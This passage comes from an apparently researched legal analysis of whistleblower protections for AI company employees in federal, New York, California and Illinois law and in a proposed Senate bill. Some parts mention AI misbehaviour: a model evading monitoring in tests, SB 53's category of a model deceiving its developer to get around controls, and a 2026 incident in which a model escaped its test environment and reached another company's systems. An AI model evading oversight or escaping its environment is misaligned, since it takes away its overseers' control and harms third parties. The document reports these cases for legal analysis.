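| Former employees | Not mentioned | Protected if they made the report before leaving |
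| Contractors and subcontractors themselves | Only their employees are protected | Protected too |
| Retaliation that an official asks for | Forbidden, unless the official gives a binding order within their authority | Always forbidden; the agency can propose disciplining the official |
| Refusing an order | Not mentioned | Protected if obeying would break a law related to a contract or grant |
| Arbitration | Not mentioned | Agreements made before a dispute can't force the employee into arbitration |
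| Danger | A separate item in section 4701 but not in section 4712 | A separate item in both |
| Intelligence work | Excluded | Exclusion removed |

The change to the danger category is small but useful. With danger as a separate item in both statutes, employers could no longer argue that the closing words of section 4712's list apply to it. But the bill does not say that a danger can be unrelated to a contract, so employers could still argue from the law's purpose that a connection is required.

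The rule on former employees would help someone who makes a report while employed and whose company cancels their shares because of it after they leave. It would not cover someone who resigns before reporting, as AI staff have often done. For example, all five OpenAI signers of the Right to Warn letter who gave their names had already left the company.

The protection for refusing an order applies only when obeying the order would break a law related to a contract or grant. It would not cover an engineer who refused to release a dangerous model if the release broke no such law.

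On 20 July the House passed H.R. 5578, which is nearly identical to the Senate bill but keeps the intelligence exclusions. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported that the two chambers had to settle their differences before the president could sign a bill. The exclusions matter more for AI companies than for most contractors because the government is quickly moving AI models on to classified networks.

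On 30 November the House debated S. 4631. The bill won a voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved it, postponed the decision by objecting that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) reported that the House had listed the postponed vote for the next day, on a version "as amended". If the House passes the amended version, the Senate will have to approve it too. The bill will lapse if the chambers have not agreed before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

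### The three test reports at a Pentagon contractor

Suppose the company in the three test reports has a Defense Department contract, and the employee, who works on an unrelated commercial team, writes to the department's inspector general.

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen, should be protected. Courts are likely to borrow the *Chambers* factors, and the report is strong on them. The company's best defence is that the release has nothing to do with its Pentagon work. The employee can answer with the wording of section 4701, and can do so more easily if the military is going to use the same model.

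The choice of recipient matters more for a contractor's employee than for a federal scientist. An employee who calls a journalist because release is only three weeks away would lose the statute's protection. The employee could get publicity more quickly by telling a member of Congress, who is on the statute's list of recipients. The test results may also contain trade secrets, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only reports of suspected violations of law. Section 4701 forbids the company from punishing the employee but doesn't expressly prevent a trade secrets lawsuit, although the employee could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation.

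Report B, that current training methods will eventually produce AI systems nobody can control, would probably not qualify for protection, as in a government laboratory, because the danger is not specific. A contractor's employee may be better able to make it specific. If the company is about to supply the Pentagon with a model that has evaded monitoring in tests, the employee can name the system, the delivery date and the people at risk. That report would also relate to the contract. But if the customer is one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, the current exclusion would probably remove the protection.

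Protection for Report C, about the chatbot that worsens delusions, depends most on whether the danger must relate to the contract. The danger should again be specific enough, but the product is commercial and its victims are members of the public. Under the better reading of section 4701, the employee is protected anyway. This puts the employee in a stronger position than the CAISI scientist, who had to show the government's connection to the chatbot. If a court required a connection to the contract, the employee would need evidence that the company also supplies the chatbot to the military.

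## New York: a violation or a danger

New York's general whistleblower law for private employers, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, uses the same phrase as the federal statutes, "substantial and specific danger", but applies whether or not the employer receives government money. Any company with at least one employee counts as an employer.

Until January 2022, a worker was protected only for reporting a violation of law that also created such a danger. Since then, a reasonable belief that there is either a violation or such a danger has been enough.

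### The wording before and after

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021), the bill that made the change, shows both the old and new text. The old text protected employees who disclosed a practice "in violation of law, rule or regulation" only if the violation created "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The only exception to the danger requirement was health care fraud.

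The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers a practice that the employee "reasonably believes is in violation of law, rule or regulation" or "reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Danger, which the old text required, is now a separate ground for protection.

The amendment made several other changes:

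| Subject | Before 26 January 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Independent contractors | Not protected | Individuals covered, unless they are employers themselves |
| Reports made as part of the job | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Telling the employer before a public body | Always required | A good-faith effort required, with five exceptions |
| Time limit for suing | One year for most employees | Two years |
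| Jury trial | Not mentioned | Available |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Available if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton |

### Claims under the old wording

Some claims failed because the violation was not dangerous enough. In *Starikov v Ceva Freight* (2017), an employee complained about breaches of federal customs law, and the court dismissed the claim because the breaches did not affect public health. In a 2008 New York appeal, the employer had broken a federal rule by leaving tanker trucks with hazardous materials unattended on a public street. The court still found no substantial and specific danger, and called the alleged risk speculative.

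Other claims failed because the worker could not prove a violation. New York's highest court held in *Webb-Weber* (2014) that the violation must actually have occurred and that a reasonable belief was not enough, so a worker who reported a lawful danger could not win.

Michael Spiegel's case shows the difference the amendment made. Spiegel, who worked at a hotel's front desk, complained that windows without safety bars were wide open, that flammable materials blocked a fire exit and that the hotel lacked construction permits. The hotel later dismissed him. A trial judge rejected his whistleblower claim because he had not proved an actual violation. The state's intermediate appeals court revived the claim in *Spiegel v 226 Realty LLC* (2024). It held that the amendment applied retroactively because the legislature had meant it to correct a restrictive law. The court did not decide whether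 the open windows and blocked exit were a substantial and specific danger.

### The danger category in court since 2022

Decisions based on danger alone seem to be rare. The clearest example is *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), from the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. In January 2024 Nicole Cueto told a senior colleague that her manager was coughing persistently and working close to other staff without a mask. The colleague asked the manager to work from home for the rest of the day. The company dismissed Cueto about two weeks later.

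Justice Paul Goetz considered the two categories separately. He found that Cueto could not reasonably have believed the company was breaking the law, because New York's emergency COVID orders had expired in 2021. Health guidelines and the company's own health practices did not count as law. He then rejected the danger claim as "too speculative" and dismissed the case.

Goetz took his test for danger from decisions under the old wording. The danger must be more than speculation, reach a certain level, and generally threaten the public at large. He found nothing in the legislative history suggesting that lawmakers wanted to widen the meaning of public danger. That is a fair point about the phrase itself, which they did not change. But under the amended text, what the employee reasonably believed also matters, and Goetz's brief discussion of danger does not address it. A later court could be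 more generous, especially since *Spiegel* treats the amendment as a remedy for an overly strict law.

In *Green v Saratoga A.R.C* (1996), a danger to certain residents of a facility was not enough to meet the "public at large" requirement. By contrast, British law protects reports of danger to any individual, and American federal employees have succeeded with reports of hazards to their co-workers.

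*Lawlor v Wymbs* (2023) is more encouraging for whistleblowers. The employer had allegedly let a visitor enter the workplace without a mask early in the pandemic. The appeals court accepted this as a public danger at the pleading stage, because there were no vaccines yet and staff could have passed a deadly virus to their families and others. It did not require anyone to have fallen ill. Lawlor had also alleged violations of COVID rules, so the case did not depend on danger alone. The employee in *Cueto* also complained about possible infection at work, but the circumstances there created less danger.

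Judges do not always treat a violation and a danger as alternative grounds for protection. In *Batayneh v Reunited Clothing, LLC* (2025), an employee claimed that her company had told her not to return from maternity leave because her sister had accused the chief executive of fraud. The judge dismissed the claim partly because fraud does not endanger public health. This is hard to reconcile with the current text, under which a reasonable belief in a violation is enough. In *Ophir v Koneksa Health* (2026), another trial judge allowed a claim to proceed after a complaint that a female employee's drink had been spiked. Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim, Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026) quotes a passage from the decision that mentions only a reasonable belief in a violation.

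The mistake in *Batayneh* hurts people who report violations that endanger no one. It should not affect an employee of an AI company who reports a danger that breaks no law, because reports of dangerous practices are protected even on that judge's reading.

### Which AI staff are covered

If a developer hires a freelance tester directly, the tester can use section 740 unless they are an employer. The law protects employees whether or not the report is part of their job, so safety researchers face no equivalent of Ireland's "function" exclusion.

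New York's law appears to cover former employees even if they resign before reporting, which S. 4631, the contractors bill in Congress, would not do. Retaliation includes penalising a former employee or harming their future employment, so a developer that cancelled a former researcher's vested shares because of a report could face a claim.

The danger must come from "an activity, policy or practice of the employer". Releasing a model is an activity of the company that releases it. But an employee of an outside testing firm who reports a danger from a client's model is reporting the client's activity rather than the employer's, and may have no protection if the testing firm retaliates.

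Section 740 doesn't say how close a worker's connection with New York must be. Staff at a developer's New York office are the easiest case. Someone who works from home in Brooklyn for a San Francisco company has a good argument for coverage, because the work and the effects of the dismissal are both in New York. A San Francisco employee whose manager is in New York has a much weaker one. The statute lets employees sue in the county where they live, where the retaliation occurred or where the employer has its main office, but this rule only covers the choice of court within the state.

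### Whom to tell, and when

The law protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. Public bodies include members of Congress and state legislatures, the police, and any federal, state or local agency. An employee of an AI company could therefore report to CAISI, which the contractor statutes don't list. New York's list does not include journalists or foreign agencies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

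The definition of "supervisor" covers anyone who directs the employee's work, and also managers who can correct "the violation of the law, rule or regulation" in question. Lawmakers did not add danger to the second part, which looks like a drafting oversight. An employee who reports a lawful danger only to the compliance department may therefore have told nobody who counts as a supervisor. It is safer to tell their own boss as well. Under the federal contractor statutes, the compliance department is the safer choice, so an employee who might need both laws is safer telling both the boss and the compliance department.

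Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. This isn't necessary if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare;
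- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm;
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The last exception suits employees of AI companies best, since their managers have often seen the same test results. The first is riskier to rely on because it applies where there *is* an imminent danger, with no reference to the employee's belief. An employee who reasonably but wrongly thinks the danger is imminent might therefore lose protection.

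New York also protects employees who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. Unlike S. 4631, its law covers an engineer who refuses to help release a model they reasonably believe is dangerous, even if the release is legal. The clause doesn't say to whom an employee must object. An employee might argue that it covers a public objection, but a court could well reply that this reading would make the list of recipients pointless.

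### Remedies

A court can order the company to reinstate the employee or pay compensation for future earnings instead. It can also award lost pay and benefits, legal costs, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. If the claim had no basis in law or fact, the employee may have to pay the company's legal costs.

The employer has a defence if it acted for reasons other than the report. Unlike the federal statutes, the New York statute does not require clear and convincing evidence of those reasons. It also has no clause that cancels confidentiality agreements or forbids compulsory arbitration, so the right to a jury may be of little use to someone who has agreed to arbitrate.

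### Why the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was introduced that March. It protected employees who told the developer or the state attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain uses or actions of a model. The protection explicitly applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law".

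The amended Senate text that the legislature passed in June 2025 no longer contained the section. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendments, but the text they replaced already lacked the section. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the office of Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, thought the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

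"Most" is fair, but "all" is not. Section 740 is more generous in some ways, since it has no threshold of 100 casualties and allows reports to many more public bodies. But the deleted section would have added several things:

- It covered *risk*, and did not require the danger to be specific.
- It included purely financial disasters, such as a cyberattack that costs billions but injures no one.
- It covered corporate officers and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks.
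- It forbade developers to prevent disclosures, which would have helped employees bound by confidentiality agreements.
- It let employees go to the attorney general without telling the company first.

The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may still help whistleblowers by giving them more violations to report. Under section 740, breaching a company's internal policy is not a violation of law, as Cueto discovered. But the Act requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. From January 2027, staff who report that their company is ignoring its framework will be reporting a violation.

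The March 2026 amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, the employee in Report A could have reported the release as illegal, but now has to rely on the danger category.

### Other states

Besides New York and California, a few states protect some private-sector reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Maine's Whistleblowers' Protection Act covers good-faith reports of practices that the employee has reasonable cause to believe would put anyone's health or safety at risk, which is closer to the British category than to New York's. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects employees who object to practices they reasonably believe conflict with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare. An AI company's employee in New Jersey may not need to show that the company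 broke a law, but must still identify a public policy. New York's amended section 740 closely mirrors the New Jersey act's language, according to JD Supra's *Employers Beware*.

### The three test reports in New York

Suppose the employee works in a developer's New York office.

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen, should qualify. The company would probably cite the tanker trucks, because the model, like an unattended tanker, harms people only if something else happens, in this case a criminal using it. The employee should answer with the test results and evidence of how many people will have access, since facts about the circumstances made the danger in *Lawlor* more than speculation. Three weeks is enough time to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. The employee may be able to skip that step if the supervisor is one of the managers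 who dropped the safeguard. A call to a newspaper would probably not be protected.

Report B, that current training methods will eventually produce AI systems nobody can control, would probably not be protected. A judge found the risk from a coughing manager too speculative, so a danger from systems that don't yet exist will be hard to prove. The report also concerns the whole industry, while section 740 covers only the employer's own practices. The deleted RAISE section would have suited this employee better. It required a substantial risk of critical harm from the developer's activities, and the employee could have argued that the company's current training already created one.

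Report C is helped by the fact that the chatbot, which worsens delusions, may already be harming people. The company might cite *Green* to argue that a small share of users is not the public at large. But the residents in *Green* lived in one facility, whereas anyone can use a public chatbot, and a small share of a very large number of users is still a lot of people. If children use the chatbot, the employee may also be able to go to a public body without telling a supervisor first.

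## California: danger reports limited to catastrophic risk

Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where the general whistleblower law covers only reports of legal violations. Since January 2026, the state's AI safety statute, SB 53, has also protected some reports of danger where no law has been broken, but only if they come from certain employees and the danger could be catastrophic.

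### The general law

California's *LAB Code § 1102.5* (2026) protects employees in every industry who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation.

California protects some reports of dangers that break no law. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a staff notice from a state university, lists unsafe working conditions, but only those that affect employees' own safety or health. The state also protects health care workers who report unsafe patient care. Neither rule covers an employee who reports that their company is about to release a dangerous AI model to the public.

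In 2025 a working group set up by Governor Gavin Newsom published draft recommendations on AI, the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. In response, Bullock and Arnold (2025) said that a new law protecting AI staff who report violations would largely duplicate section 1102.5. They recommended adding a danger category with the federal wording, "substantial and specific danger". They also objected to a passage that seemed to protect reports of lawful risks only where a company had broken its own policies, because such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

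### What SB 53 added

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for two kinds of report. One is a report that the developer has violated SB 53's own rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and misleading statements. The other, a danger category, is a report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

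A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
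- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

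Because of the exclusion for federal activity, an employee who fears a lawful military use of a model would have to rely on the federal contractor statutes instead.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Once a company qualifies, the danger category covers all its foundation models, including smaller ones.

### Who is a covered employee

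Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can use the danger category. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
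- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that anyone in information security arguably addresses the risk of unauthorised access. That reading could cover a substantial share of a developer's staff, while the narrowest would cover only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide.

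Even a generous reading leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, and probably also a product designer who came across alarming test results in a shared folder. California's danger category protects almost no one except people whose job is to detect a danger, a group that Ireland's "function" exclusion can leave unprotected.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. A company that chooses to write has to decide which employees are covered, and an employee who gets a letter will have good evidence that the company considers them covered.

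### Whom to tell

A covered employee can report a danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They can go to the Attorney General without telling the company first. CAISI should count as a federal authority, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that members of Congress may not. The statute doesn't protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency.

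The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells that office about a violation of law, but not one who tells it about a danger that breaks no law.

According to *CalCompute* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, covered employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, where a caller's identity must stay confidential during the initial review. The Attorney General can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But if the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

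Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. They must update the employee every month on the investigation and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

Employees can use this channel if they report in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported fear may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates. Identifying them may not be difficult if only a small team can use the channel.

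### Remedies

The two-step burden of proof is the same as for American federal employees. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can't use a contract to prevent a protected report.

The financial remedies are less certain. The statute mentions legal fees but not compensation or punitive damages, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that this omission will cause further litigation. SB 53 does preserve remedies under other state laws. The state's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

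SB 53 also gives way if it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, or if federal law preempts it.

### How the bill narrowed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The table compares the whistleblower protections that the Judiciary Committee described in spring 2025 with those in the final law.

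| Subject | March 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Employees protected | All employees of the developer | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What the employee reports | A "critical risk" | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Single incident | Not mentioned | Required |
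| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | A wide range, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Violations | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any violation of SB 53's rules for developers |

The final law is broader in two respects. It halves the number of casualties, and it covers more kinds of violation.

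Most of the narrowing came late in the bill's passage. A California Legislature analysis of the 2 September version still referred to protections for contractors, but amendments on 5 September removed contractors, according to the Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). The changes were large enough that the Assembly's privacy committee held another hearing on 11 September, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

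The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets, and that the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly.

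Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that narrowing the definition of a whistleblower threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, complained that the law now covered only certain staff and certain kinds of threat.

The danger category covers only risk, so it never requires harm to have happened, and employees can also report violations that have hurt nobody. The newspaper therefore overstates the problem when it reports that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees are protected only after someone has been hurt. It treats the four critical safety incidents as a list of what employees can report, but the list helps define who is a covered employee and which incidents the developer must disclose.

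### Danger, scale and cause

A report under SB 53 has to meet two tests. The first is the ordinary danger test, since "specific and substantial" probably means the same as the federal "substantial and specific." Courts are likely to apply the *Chambers* factors of likelihood, timing and the nature of the harm. The second test is whether the danger results from a catastrophic risk, which depends on the scale and cause of the harm.

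An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that both tests are met, including the one on the number of casualties. That still requires some basis for thinking that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. Rosenberg overstated this burden in telling the Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Few people can confidently estimate casualties from a kind of accident that has never happened, and the Institute for Law & AI reasonably worries that many employees will stay silent.

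The threshold also excludes some serious dangers. On its face, a risk of 49 deaths is not enough. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents could fall outside the law because the deaths would not result from a single incident. A human-directed cyberattack does not count, however many people it harms.

*Trust but Verify*, a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes recent incidents in which AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If a model did this with no meaningful human oversight, an employee could probably identify a listed cause, but they would also need reason to believe that such an attack could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

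### The case for a threshold

Business groups opposed the danger category even with the threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that existing law drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct. They wrote that in research, people may disagree significantly about what is risky, and that words like "specific and substantial danger" are inherently subjective. They also argued that other laws already protected people who reported danger. But one of their examples, section 6310 of the Labor Code, concerns unsafe workplaces, and another, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mainly concerns corporate fraud.

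The objection that danger is subjective is a better argument for a threshold than for having no danger category. Without a threshold, a developer might face claims over every product that an employee considered harmful, such as a chatbot that gives poor medical advice or one that encourages dieting. Limiting the category to catastrophic risks keeps most of these disputes out of court and concentrates protection on the reports that the state most needs to hear. Limiting protection to safety staff should make those reports better informed.

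The catastrophic-risk threshold may be easier to apply than it looks, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. If the company's own assessment concludes that they could, an employee can cite that assessment as evidence.

Still, the threshold's list of causes is more useful than its casualty figure. The list excludes most ordinary products, and employees can usually tell whether a danger is on it. The casualty figure adds little clarity, because experts are likely to disagree about how many people a model might kill. California could have kept the list and dropped the figure, and the ordinary test would still have excluded trivial and speculative dangers.

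### After the first year

Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed, which will provide official information about how employees use the law. The figures will be anonymous and combined, and will not show how many employees reported only to their company or to a federal authority.

By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law doesn't require the department to reconsider the definitions of a covered employee or a catastrophic risk.

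### Illinois: a narrow category beside a wide one

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says the law mirrors SB 53. The Act copies California's danger category, casualty threshold and definition of a covered employee almost word for word. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients and takes effect in January 2027.

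Illinois already protects reports of a much wider range of dangers, so the resemblance is misleading. Section 15 of the state's Whistleblower Act, *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, protects any employee who reports a practice that they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It sets no minimum number of casualties and does not list qualifying causes. The employee can tell a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. The new AI law expressly preserves these rights.

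The older Whistleblower Act may also be more useful in court. SB 315 expressly creates no private right of action for violations, and it omits California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees, so an employee dismissed for reporting a catastrophic danger would probably sue under the older act.

SB 315 also adds a rule to the Whistleblower Act that protects employees who in good faith disclose violations of the AI law. The rule does not specify a recipient, so an employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to a journalist. It would not protect someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken.

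### The three test reports in San Francisco

Suppose that the employee works on a frontier developer's safety team in San Francisco and takes each report to the Attorney General.

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen, may well qualify. Help with biological weapons is a listed cause, and the test results and release date make the danger specific. The company could argue that the help is not "expert-level". The employee could best respond with evidence that untrained people completed steps that normally require an expert.

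The company could also argue that the same information is available elsewhere, but a rival's chatbot would not count because the source must be something other than a foundation model. Scattered scientific papers would not necessarily be "substantially similar" to instructions that answer a user's questions one by one. The employee should also explain how easily the pathogen spreads, to support a belief that one release could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A colleague in the marketing department who reported the same evidence would probably not be protected.

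In Report B, an employee warns that current training methods will eventually produce AI systems nobody can control. The report meets the catastrophic-risk requirement, which most reports would fail, because evading a developer's control is a listed cause and the potential harm far exceeds the threshold. But the danger is still not specific, since the employee names no model or date. The March 2025 version would have suited this employee better because it required only a foreseeable and material risk.

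Report C, about the chatbot that worsens delusions, should meet the ordinary danger test, because the harm may already be happening and the company's own data support the report. But it fails the catastrophic risk test. Worsening a user's delusions is not a listed cause, and each user is harmed separately, so even thousands of victims would not make it a single incident. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, reaches the same conclusion about a similar example, in which an employee discloses that AI models can contribute to psychotic episodes.

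If the same employee worked in the company's Chicago office, Illinois's general law would probably protect Report C. New York's general law might also protect it if the employee worked there. In San Francisco, the employee would have to find a law that the chatbot violates to qualify for protection.

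## Bills in Congress: danger reports by AI workers

Congress has not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers, so employees' protection depends on where they work and whether the company has federal contracts. The main proposal to change this is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025). It would protect AI workers in every state who report dangers, without the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. Of two later House proposals, one covers only reports of federal law violations and the other has no whistleblower provision.

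### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against workers for reporting any of the following:

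- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology.

The bill uses the term "AI violation" for both violations of law and failures to respond to a danger, although a failure to respond need not break any law. The dangers it covers include those to national security, so the category is wider than the one for federal employees, which covers only public health and safety. An employee could report that a model would help a foreign army read American military communications, without having to predict any injuries.

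The security category requires neither a violation nor a danger. An employee who found a leading model's weights on a poorly protected server would not have to show who might steal them or what harm would follow. But it covers only technology at least comparable to the state of the art at the time. The other two categories cover nearly all AI, although the bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

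The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It sets no minimum for the employer's size or computing power, so it would apply to a start-up, or to a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

The bill would only partly protect staff of outside testing firms. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so a tester could sue the testing firm for retaliation but not the developer whose model the firm tests. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Their paper is a joint analysis by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA).

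### Recipients and remedies

Workers could report to the Attorney General, "the appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. This last group is wider than its equivalent in the federal contractor statutes and would probably include a safety team that can delay a release.

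The press is not on the list, and the bill makes no exception for emergencies. CAISI may not be on it either, because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as non-regulatory. An employee who wanted CAISI's scientists to see a report would be safer also sending it to a member of Congress or the FBI.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would follow the same two-step rule that applies to federal employees.

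The bill allows several years for a lawsuit, with an absolute limit of ten. But an employee can sue only after complaining to the Secretary, and the bill takes the rules for those complaints from a law for airline workers, which sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who waited a year to complain might therefore lose the right to sue.

A worker who wins would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Double back pay is generous compared with most whistleblower laws, but an AI company worker's shares may be worth far more than the salary. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

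No contract could waive these rights, and the bill expressly applies this rule to agreements that require arbitration first. That would rule out the argument that succeeded in *Robertson*, where an arbitration agreement kept a whistleblower employed by a contractor out of court.

The bill leaves it unclear whether employees may disclose trade secrets when they report a lawful danger. It protects only "lawful" acts, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A developer could argue that an employee who sent Congress confidential test results about a lawful danger had acted unlawfully. The employee could reply that the bill expressly protects providing such information. Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

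### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Federal employees qualify for protection if they disclose a substantial and specific danger. To qualify under S. 1792, AI workers would have to report a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. Their protection would therefore depend partly on the employer's conduct, and the bill does not define an appropriate response.

An incident in 2026 shows the difficulty. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment during cybersecurity tests by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had identified the risk beforehand and reported it to the government. If the employee had instead told a manager first that the test environment looked weak, and the company had dismissed the employee the next morning, the company could argue that it had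 only just learned of the danger, so the report could not have been about a failure to respond. The employee might answer that running the tests in a weak environment was already a failure. This argument would be unnecessary under British law or the American law for federal employees.

So the phrase creates a gap in protection for the earliest reports, which are the most useful because the company still has time to act. It also means that if the company says it is investigating, the employee has to guess how long an appropriate investigation should take.

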